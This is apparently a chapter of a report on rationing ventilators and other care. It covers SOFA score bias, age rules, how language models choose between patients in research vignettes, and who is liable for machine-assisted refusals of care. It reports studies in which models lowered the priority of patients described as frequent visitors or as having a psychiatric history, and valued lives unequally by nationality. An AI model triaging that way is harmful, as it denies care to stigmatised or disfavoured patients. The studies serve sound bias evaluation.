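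Disability groups objected, and NICE changed the guidance within days. The new version told doctors to assess patients individually, without the scale, if they were under 65 or had a learning disability, autism or a stable long-term disability such as cerebral palsy. The scale still applied to other older patients, the group researchers had designed it for.

### Age as a disputed case

The American agreements also restricted the use of age. Arizona may no longer put younger patients first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). According to a statement on the Utah agreement in Disability Scoop's *States Pressured To Remove Disability Bias From Medical Care Guidelines* (2020), stereotypes should not lower older people's priority.

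Yet leaving age out makes a score less accurate and leads to more deaths. In St Louis, SOFA underestimated the risk to patients over 80. In Ellen's study, SOFA-2 also predicted too few deaths among patients aged 75 and over, and it predicted too many among those under 45.

Herington and colleagues estimated how many lives different rules would save with one ventilator for every two patients. They assumed that everyone without a ventilator would die. The table shows how many more lives each rule would save than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

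| Rule | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020: SOFA, chronic illness and age | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Full SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York: SOFA in three groups | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland: SOFA groups and severe chronic illness | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

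Black and Hispanic patients gained most from the rules that used age because they were younger, averaging 56 and 53 years old, compared with 64 for white patients. The youngest-first rule also saved the most lives in Chicago, where 34.7% of patients survived under it, compared with 31.1% under a lottery.

In the Chicago simulation, 24% of patients aged 80 and over survived under the lottery, compared with 2.6% under youngest-first, so a strict age ranking comes close to excluding them outright. Colorado's 2020 rule used age as one of several considerations and still achieved most of the gain in Rochester. Age is therefore easier to defend as part of a prediction, which can sometimes rank a fit 80-year-old above a much sicker 50-year-old, than as the sole basis for ranking.

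Herington and colleagues describe New York's rule as "levelling down", in which equality leaves some groups worse off and hardly benefits anyone. The comparison with the full SOFA score supports this, since using New York's three groups saves about one more white patient per 1,000 but 25 fewer Black and 34 fewer Hispanic patients per 1,000. The comparison with youngest-first is less clear, because youngest-first saves about nine fewer white patients per 1,000 than New York's rule. The Hispanic figures also come from only 152 admissions.

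### Removing or capping kidney points

The simplest repair is to remove the component that causes the error. Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA without creatinine was less miscalibrated by race. In 2021, Colorado kept creatinine but changed how doctors score it. Colorado Politics (2022) reports that the state's committee acted on evidence that Black patients had better outcomes than white patients with equal scores.

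Removing creatinine from the score also discards a warning of sudden kidney failure, which can kill. Capping the points for patients with known chronic disease would keep the warning for everyone else. Staff could do better by counting only the rise above a patient's usual level, but that requires an earlier blood test, which people who rarely see a doctor may not have. Neither change would correct the opposite error in the clotting points or help the Boston patients whose scores were high because they were sicker.

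### Adjusting for neighbourhood disadvantage

Tolchin and colleagues propose giving patients from deprived areas slightly higher priority, as the Pittsburgh framework already does. They had not tested how this would affect racial disparities. Results from Boston suggest the effect might be small, because Riviello and colleagues found a racial difference in priority but no difference between patients from socially vulnerable areas and others. UPMC's weighted drug lottery, which also took patients' neighbourhoods into account, raised Black patients' share of the winners by only two percentage points.

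The number of lives lost depends on how much weight the adjustment gets. Under the Pittsburgh rules, a patient with a 49% risk of dying gets 2 points, and one with a 5% risk gets 1. Taking a point off because the first patient lives in a poor area makes their scores equal. If the tie-breaker then favours the first patient, the expected number of survivors falls from 0.95 to 0.51. A smaller adjustment, used only to break ties, would lose far fewer lives but also change fewer decisions. Any version will help some well-off people who live in poor areas and miss poor people who live in rich ones.

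### Reserving part of the supply

A hospital could instead set aside some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and rank patients separately within each category. Miller and colleagues note that reserves have worked for donated organs and school vouchers, but they do not estimate how reserves would affect ventilator allocation.

The order in which staff fill the reserved and unreserved places matters as much as the size of the reserve. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and reserves three for patients from disadvantaged areas. It ranks all its patients by chance of survival, and those from disadvantaged areas are 2nd, 6th, 9th, 11th and 12th. If staff fill the reserved places first, the patients ranked 2nd, 6th and 9th take them, and the other seven ventilators go to the best-ranked of the rest. The same ten patients would have been treated without any reserve.

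If staff fill the seven open places first, the patients ranked 2nd and 6th get ventilators by rank. The reserve then goes to the 9th, 11th and 12th, so five disadvantaged patients get ventilators instead of three. The 8th and 10th miss out. If those two had a 60% chance of survival and the 11th and 12th had 50%, the reserve would save 0.2 fewer lives on average. That loss is modest, but it would grow if the gap in chances of survival were wider. The hospital would also need a rule for releasing reserved ventilators when no eligible patient is waiting.

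### Retraining on better outcomes

A model can learn unfairness from the outcome it is trained to predict. Deaths in hospital partly reflect decisions to limit treatment, and these differ by race. In Miller's study, 94.4% of Black patients' stays involved full treatment, compared with 90.3% of white patients'. Training a model only on patients who received full treatment, so that it predicts what treatment can achieve, would probably not be enough to remove the unfairness. When Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis with only those patients, SOFA's racial error persisted.

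Revising a score with new data can also leave old errors in place if nobody checks its accuracy in each group. The revision of SOFA used millions of patient encounters, yet SOFA-2's AUC in Boston fell from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. Even a check by group can miss patients with incomplete records. Race was missing from the records of 14.3% of Ellen's patients, and 14.1% of those patients died, almost twice the overall rate. SOFA-2 underestimated their risk more than that of any recorded racial group, and a hospital that tested the score only on patients with complete records would have missed this error.

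## What language models do when asked to choose between patients

Researchers can check a SOFA score's predictions against death records. A language model can name the patient who should be treated without making a prediction, and no hospital record shows whether that choice was right. Researchers have therefore given models short invented cases, called vignettes, and often compared the models' answers with those of people who read the same cases. The models' choices change with the facts in the vignette, the answer options and the wording of the question.

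### One kidney, and a patient who smoked

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in early 2026. They ran seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations.

In the main vignette, two patients need the same donated kidney, and the one who misses out will probably die within a year. They are identical except that one smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, which can damage the kidneys. That patient has since stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects after a transplant as the other. The model can choose either patient or pick one at random.

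In an earlier study, people who answered these questions gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit 67.6% of the time. Reasoning models did so 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%. Most of the remaining answers were to pick a patient at random.

In a related vignette, the models held patients about as responsible for their own habits as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a 5-point scale. But the models rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of the habit, averaging 5.6 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment–consequence gap.

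They also looked at the reasons given by five configurations. In 279 trials, the model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, the text acknowledged the responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment as the reason for setting it aside. This count comes from a keyword search. For the two GPT models, the raw reasoning was not available, so the search used explanations written for the reader. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its answer.

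Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the habit in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. In the test of written reasons, it decided randomly only 41% of the time, while GPT-5.5, from the same company, did so every time. A hospital that switched to a cheaper model from the same supplier could therefore get different answers to the same case.

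The models' choices also depended on what the patients had known. When both had known that the habit could cause kidney failure, the models chose the patient without it in 24.2% of trials, compared with 7.5% when neither had known or could easily have found out. People's ratings of responsibility and fault hardly changed with this information. A model that penalises patients less for risks they didn't know about will be more lenient towards patients from places with poor health information. Some people would call that fair, while others would say that what patients knew is irrelevant to who needs a kidney.

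The models' preference for chance came partly from how they were tested. Each model answered a long series of cases in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, though random choice was still the most common answer. A model that has just decided randomly several times therefore seems more likely to do so again.

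### Why the human majority does not settle it

Hosseini and colleagues describe how models and people differ but don't say who is right. The American Medical Association's rule against penalising patients for contributing to their illness permits the usual model answer but not the human majority's. Agreeing with most people does not prove an answer right. For example, a model that copied the public's preference for saving people without disabilities would discriminate against disabled patients.

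Disagreeing with the majority doesn't prove that a model has good judgement either. Companies train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, and this training may explain part of the preference for chance. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because the models also rated the alternative as unfair and because reasoning tended to strengthen the preference. But training could also affect the ratings and the reasoning, so neither observation rules out training as the full explanation.

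The result also provides little evidence about the choice between a lottery and a ranking by survival. The two kidney patients have the same prospects, so drawing lots does not lower the chance of saving a life. It would if their prospects differed widely, but the experiment did not include a case like that.

### Why earlier models rarely flipped a coin

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers and John Dickerson seems to contradict these findings. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested nine older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vignettes gave each patient's age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third answer, people used it across nearly all the pairs of patients, but models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve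 the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models respond differently to the words "flip a coin" and "decide randomly" by giving five models four versions of the third answer.

| Wording of the third answer | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

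The wording had some effect, but far too little to explain the difference between the experiments. The researchers suggest that the earlier patients differed in ways people commonly treat as relevant, such as age, so the models had a basis for preferring one of them. In the later vignettes, the only difference was a past habit, which the text said would not affect the outcome.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In some of the earlier pairs, the patients differed only in how much they drank, and the models generally chose the lighter drinker. Those vignettes did not say that the patients had equal prospects, so a model could have treated heavy drinking as a sign of a worse outcome. The models also differed, since only one of the nine in the earlier experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, was in the later one. Running the earlier vignettes on the later models, with and without a sentence about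 equal prospects, would show which difference matters.

A vignette about hip surgery gives some support to the medical reading. In this vignette, smoking does not cause the patient's arthritis but raises the risk of infection and poor healing after the operation. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip trials, although it decided randomly in every kidney and lung cancer trial. Most other models changed little, so the average across models did not shift significantly.

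### Less disagreement, and stricter priorities

Dickerson and colleagues also compared how often an answer went against the most common choice. People's answers did so 17.3% of the time, and the models' answers between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, even though the researchers asked each model the same 14 questions 60 times with settings that allow varied answers. A doctor who consulted one of these models would not learn that about one person in six disagreed.

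In another test, 289 people compared eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. They generally gave age the most weight, but sometimes preferred an older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else differed. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

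Such a strict ordering could be dangerous in triage. A model that always put age first would choose a 49-year-old with a 10% chance of survival over a 50-year-old with a 90% chance. The test does not show that any model would make that choice, because its patients were 40 years apart in age and the vignettes gave no survival chances.

Most models and people chose the same patient when that patient had every advantage. When the considerations conflicted, most models often disagreed with the human majority. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. Easy pairs would raise the average agreement rate, which could hide these disagreements in the harder cases where a doctor might want advice.

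Training on people's answers helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on the same people's next ten decisions. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of a simple decision tree. When a coin flip was allowed, the trained models used it, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the flips that people made.

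### One added detail in an emergency record

Hospital records, unlike kidney vignettes, include outcomes against which a model's answers can be checked. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used such records in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models to predict which patient would deteriorate and to say who should have priority.

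Given neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who deteriorated. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies, and asked the models again. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*).

Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the models' choice away from the patient who got worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Both percentages are the worst results for any combination of model and hospital, so the average effects were smaller. In a disaster, each such reversal could deny a bed to the patient who most needed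 it.

Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some of the paired phrases also differed in their facts, such as "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day has a different medical problem from one who is stable on treatment, so a model could reasonably respond differently, although it is hard to see why the heroin should lower the patient's priority.

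Another limit of the design is that the researchers added the detail to a patient they already knew would deteriorate, so any detail that lowered the priority counted as harmful. If frequent visitors really are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill, a model that took this into account would choose better on average and still fail this test. To find out whether the models' adjustment is too large, researchers would need to compare real frequent visitors with other patients.

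Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts in those three models, but other tests have found demographic bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined combinations of sex and race in emergency triage and reported bias. They also found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) used 32 patient characteristics, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discrimination through these indirect cues. The cues could remain in a hospital's records even if it removed race.

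### From the TRIAGE benchmark to later tests

Some tests have official answers. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) took 87 cases from training materials for START and JumpSTART, the version of START for children, and asked six models to put each casualty in the green, yellow, red or black category. All six models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Five of the six models did consistently better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Kirch and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling a model to follow utilitarian principles, or to follow moral duties regardless of consequences, either had no effect or made its answers worse. A plain description of the task worked best. This makes sense because START is a checklist, so a model can get the right colour without any moral theory. A high score therefore shows that a model can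 apply START, but not that it could choose between two patients with red tags.

The commercial models mostly made what the researchers call overcaring errors, assigning a casualty more resources than the official answer called for. The two open-source models mostly assigned too few. Kirch and colleagues consider assigning too few more serious, because it neglects someone in need. In a mass-casualty incident, though, giving one casualty too much can also leave another neglected.

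Models also did well at judging urgency in ordinary emergency care. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes a study by Williams and colleagues of 10,000 pairs of emergency visits. Healthcare Dive reported that the model picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs, about as well as a physician did on a smaller sample. Those pairs were easier than Jarrett's, in which both patients looked equally ill on arrival.

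More recently, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* gave six models 50 vignettes and also found an overall accuracy of 89%. The models generally recognised the cases that needed immediate emergency care, and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half the vignettes described patients who needed emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. In a flood with few working hospitals, those emergency cases would be the easy ones to sort, and sorting the other patients correctly would keep beds free.

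A hospital with its own protocol also needs to know whether a model will follow the protocol's priorities when they conflict with the model's usual answers. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 dilemmas, including runaway trolleys, transplants and overcrowded lifeboats. Ten models first chose without guidance, then with a ranked list of rules to obey.

Without guidance, nine of the ten models prioritised avoiding direct harm to a person over reducing total harm. All ten changed their answers when given the list, but several did not reliably follow even simple orderings, such as humans before animals and animals before robots. The models followed flat prohibitions better than rules that required comparing totals, such as minimising the number of people harmed.

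This could matter for a rule like Pittsburgh's on withdrawing ventilators, because a model might treat a withdrawal as direct harm and recommend against it even though the hospital had adopted the rule. But the models in Singh's test were small, with at most 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strongest models of late 2026 may follow such lists much better. The dilemmas were also far simpler than the choices on a ward with twenty patients.

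### Inferring how models trade lives

Researchers have also tried to infer how much value a model gives to different people's lives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people from different countries being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers turned the choices into a numerical value for each outcome, then fitted a curve for each country:

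value of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* is how strongly the value rises with the number of people, and *b* is the value of saving one person. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person is then worth 2.3. Saving ten Americans is worth the same, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore ten American lives for one Japanese life.

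The researchers reported roughly that rate for GPT-4o. They also found that its choices ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. The same model might answer no if asked directly whether it has any such preference.

The size of these ratios depends heavily on the formula. If *a* were 0.5 for both countries in the example, the same difference in *b* would give an exchange rate of about 100 to 1. A model with only a modest preference between countries can therefore appear to value some people enormously more than others if its answers respond too little to the number of people saved.

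Critics also objected to the question. The researchers had asked the model which state of the world it preferred, without saying that choosing one group meant the other would die. A model could have treated the options as two pieces of news and picked the more welcome one. One critic reran the experiment with the researchers' code and got an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives for each Japanese life. When the question stated that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. When another test let GPT-4o choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

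One of the original researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world, and that the two versions of the question describe different states. He also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. A later replication with newer models found only one that treated people roughly equally across both race and sex. So the unequal answers can be reproduced when models must answer immediately, but the original ten-to-one ratio is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would have done with two patients and one ventilator.

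### From an answer to an action

Many of these experiments force the model to choose between two patients. In a hospital, staff could also look for another ventilator, ask for a blood test or try a mask first. A forced choice can detect a slight preference, but it cannot show whether that preference would matter when other options exist. Letting the model decline is also a problem, because someone still has to decide. Singh and colleagues dealt with this by treating a refusal as choosing the default outcome, such as the trolley killing five people.

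Ten answers from one model show how consistent that model is under the settings used, so they are not equivalent to answers from ten people with different experiences. The results also depend on how the software picks an answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming one patient and a 40% chance of naming the other. If the software samples answers at random, 100 runs will split about 60 to 40. If it always takes the most likely answer, it will name the first patient all 100 times, even though the model's preference is no stronger.

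A shared model's preferences would also affect more patients than any one doctor's could. If 50 hospitals used the same model with the same instructions, a patient wrongly ranked low at one would probably be ranked low at the others. Doctors make mistakes too, but a patient transferred to another hospital would see a different doctor, who might not make the same mistake.

The hardest thing to infer from a model's test answers is what it would do at work. *Utility Engineering* reports that the largest models chose the option they valued most in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but these answers had no consequences. A model on a hospital ward would more likely be used to summarise charts, fill in scores or reorder a waiting list than be asked how much a life is worth.

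The kidney and emergency experiments suggest how much models' stated principles could differ from their triage decisions. When a vignette named past drug use as the only difference between two patients, most models disregarded it and cited fairness. When a similar fact was one line in an emergency record, it sometimes lowered the patient's priority. The experiments used different models, and recent drug use can be medically relevant in an emergency, so they do not prove that any one model is inconsistent. But a hospital that asked its model only whether drug users deserve equal treatment could get a reassuring answer even if the model unfairly gave them lower priority in triage.

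## Who answers for a machine-assisted refusal of care

If a hospital denies care to a patient on a program's advice, the developer can blame the hospital for how it used the program, the hospital can blame the program, and the clinician can say that the program showed no other option. Something similar happened at Stanford Medicine in December 2020 with a formula simple enough to calculate by hand.

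### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford's first wave of COVID-19 vaccine was 5,000 doses. According to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents qualified for one. Residents are doctors in training, and they treated many of the infected patients. Some senior doctors who had worked from home since March had priority over them.

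The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and those with higher scores were vaccinated first. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), staff got points for being under 25 or over 65, for how common COVID-19 was in their job and department, and for their job's share of all the tests Stanford had collected. Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned location. They said this earned them zero points, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Most were also between 25 and 65, so they got no points for age.

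Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, suggest that the formula was meant to prevent deaths rather than infections, which would favour older staff. But a 68-year-old who sees patients only by video is unlikely to catch the virus at work. The size of the shipment also mattered. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, said the first 10,000 doses would have covered most residents. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), leaders had not noticed that the first 5,000 would cover almost none of them.

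A Stanford manager told protesting residents, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Ross and Brodwin reply that people wrote all of the algorithm's rules and the computer followed them. The AI Incident Database describes the formula as rules-based but lists its technique as machine learning, which shows how easily the word "algorithm" misleads. One resident told NPR that the people who approved the results were responsible. Stanford's leaders soon apologised and took "complete responsibility".

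The chief residents wrote that leaders had found the error on Tuesday but released the list on Thursday without correcting it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to comment on this claim. He said the first lists were meant for review, but staff published them and people took them as final. The vaccine task force allegedly left the list unchanged when residents contacted it. One resident told The Stanford Daily that residents and department chairs had no part in the decision. The reporter Karen Hao told Marketplace in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that Stanford had not set up a way for staff to give feedback.

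### Designing, adopting, operating and overruling

Several different people could have prevented this, and each had a different job.

| Job | What went wrong at Stanford | The same job in ventilator triage |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tool | Rotating staff got no points for location | Choosing what to predict and how much it counts |
| Adopting it | Leaders missed the effect of a 5,000-dose cut-off | Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients |
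| Operating it | A draft list went out as final | Entering correct readings and following instructions |
| Overruling it | The list reportedly stayed the same after complaints | Stopping a refusal that is based on a mistake |

The adopters had the easiest chance to catch the error, and a designer's mistake does not excuse an adopter who never tested for it. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff a form asking for their age, job and level of training, and seen at once who would be left out.

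Stanford could also repair the damage quickly, whereas a patient wrongly refused a ventilator may die before anyone finds the error. Stanford dropped the formula, asked departments who was most at risk, and by Monday night had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. More doses were on the way, and some faculty gave up their places.

### The responsibility gap

Blame is harder to place when a program has learned its own rules. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee everything it will do, and its operators cannot change how it works. Matthias concluded that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for some of the harm it causes, a problem he called the responsibility gap.

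Suppose a flood closes a hospital's laboratory, and a model that has learned to treat missing blood tests as a good sign gives low priority to a patient whose kidneys are failing. The developer tested the model carefully on ordinary records, the hospital followed the instructions, and the nurse could not see how the model treated missing tests. The patient dies even though everyone took reasonable care, and punishing the model would be meaningless.

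The usual reply is that responsibility can mean deserving blame, having to explain what happened, or having to pay for it, and only blame requires foresight and control. Institutions can decide in advance who must explain and who must pay. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes even when no manager did anything wrong. A hospital also knows that learned models can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so it chooses that risk when it relies on one in a flood. This reply is convincing for explanation and payment. It doesn't show that someone always deserves blame, but there may be no one to blame for a rare drug reaction either.

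*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a review of 27 papers, describes several ways to assign responsibility. Under one proposal, everyone who develops or deploys a system would share responsibility and pay fees into a compensation fund. Another would make developers liable for a faulty algorithm even if they were not careless. The review also warns that developers may escape liability if they gave notice that errors were possible. Shared responsibility has a practical weakness, because a family still needs to know whom to call. One named hospital could answer to the family first and recover the money from the developer later.

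Assigning responsibility can also be unfair. If a hospital holds a clinician responsible for each recommendation she approves, but gives her seconds to decide and no way to check it, she takes the blame for a choice that others made. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### European Union: high-risk, but not until December 2027

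The EU's AI Act sets safeguards for uses of AI that are legal but high-risk, including emergency patient triage, sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, and its maker cannot change that just by requiring a human to approve the result.

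A system that shows a commander where casualties are and how warm their bodies are is exempt because it reports facts without evaluating them. One of DARPA's rescue robots would probably lose that exemption if it sorted casualties by urgency. Software that estimates patients' healing times to help manage beds falls outside the category, but the ethical algorithm for ventilators divides a patient's chance of survival by a similar estimate. If a hospital combined the two in one triage system, the Commission would assess the whole system.

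The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so fixed formulas such as Stanford's and a plain SOFA calculator would probably not count as AI. A family harmed by a badly chosen cut-off in such a formula might therefore have fewer rights than one harmed by a learned model.

Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it, under Article 26 as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They must also tell patients that they are subject to the system, according to the paragraph reproduced by activeMind.legal. Under the preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

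The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to ask a hospital to explain the role a listed high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the hospital based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to a lack of readiness among the bodies that check compliance and in the technical standards. Products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. A tool on the market before the rules begin generally has to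 comply only if its design changes significantly, but tools meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

The postponed chapter does not contain Article 86, which creates the right to an explanation, and the Act's general starting date under *Article 113* is still August 2, 2026. A patient could therefore argue that the right already exists. The hospital could answer that the rules that make a system high-risk have not started, so there is nothing to explain. The hospital probably has the better argument, but no court seems to have decided the point.

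A second uncertainty is whether the duties of notice and explanation cover triage tools that are medical devices. Software that predicts whether a patient will survive will often be a medical device, which the Act can classify as high-risk by a separate route. The duties cover only systems on the list that names triage, and the European Commission's draft does not make clear whether a triage tool classified as a medical device also counts as being on that list. If it does not, patients assessed by the tools that make the most clinical judgements could have fewer rights than those assessed by other triage systems.

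### United States: discrimination rules and liability shields

The United States has no equivalent list. The closest federal rule is under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which can include paper flowcharts as well as learned models. From May 1, 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but its ruling did not concern these duties.

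The duty to search for problem tools has a weakness because it depends on their inputs. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients even though it doesn't use race, so a search for racial inputs could miss it. Adding age made the score more accurate but would bring it within the search. The general ban on discrimination still covers SOFA, but someone has to notice the harm first.

A second 2024 regulation, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, bars hospitals that receive federal money from denying treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not deny care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life, which would rule out giving a disabled patient's extra years a fifth of their normal weight. Clinicians may still refuse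 treatment for legitimate medical reasons, such as a very low chance that it will work. Texas and 16 other states challenged the regulation in court in September 2024.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some triage software as a medical device. Congress exempted software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA treats urgency as a reason to doubt that clinicians can do this. A program used to choose between dying patients is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption. But FDA review covers whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use, and does not determine who should get a scarce ventilator.

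Liability shields can leave a patient who was refused care without a legal claim, even when someone was careless. Under the federal PREP Act, the health secretary can declare an emergency and grant immunity from most lawsuits to people who use listed drugs and devices to fight it. The main exception is wilful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In December 2020, the health department added that the protection can extend to withholding a scarce product from one person in order to give it to another. The Act's compensation fund pays only for serious injuries caused by using a product, such as a vaccine, so the family of someone who died waiting for a ventilator cannot apply.

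States passed their own liability shields during the pandemic. New York's April 2020 law protected hospitals and clinicians who acted in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence or recklessness. The state repealed it a year later. Supporters of such laws argue that clinicians who fear lawsuits might refuse to take part in triage or keep hopeless patients on ventilators. That is a good reason to protect a nurse who follows an official protocol, but a much weaker reason to protect a company that sold a faulty model or a hospital that adopted one months before the disaster without testing it.

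### Germany's two constitutional rulings

In December 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on triage, though not on triage software, in a complaint by nine people with disabilities and serious illnesses. The court held that parliament had violated the constitution's ban on disability discrimination by doing nothing to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short in a pandemic. It reasoned that the medical societies' guidance was not binding and that clinicians might treat a disability or frailty as a sign of poor prognosis when it was not. The court accepted that clinicians may choose between patients based on their chance of surviving the current illness.

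The next year, Parliament passed a law that let doctors ration intensive care in an epidemic only by patients' current and short-term chance of survival. It explicitly barred them from considering age, frailty, disability or quality of life. Two experienced specialists had to agree, and if a patient was disabled, they had to consult someone with relevant expertise. Staff could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

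Intensive care and emergency doctors objected to these limits, and in September 2025 the court struck down the law's central provisions. It held that the provisions restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to pass them. The court reasoned that parliament's power over infectious disease covers fighting an epidemic but not allocating hospital care when an epidemic overwhelms the system, which is a matter for the 16 states.

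The second ruling did not remove the protection that the first had required, so the states must provide it. For now, a German hospital that wanted to automate triage would have no federal rule to build into its software. German lawyers also disagree about whether a doctor may ever take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better prognosis. A doctor who did so could face prosecution for homicide, even if a vendor's program had recommended it.

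### Notice, reasons, appeal and compensation

Families can contest a refusal only if they know that a program influenced it. The two American regulations do not require hospitals to tell them, and the European duty has not yet taken effect. EU data protection law already entitles people to some information about automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc, Article 86 matters only where that law gives no right to an explanation. The data protection right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the law might still cover a triage score that a clinician routinely signs off.

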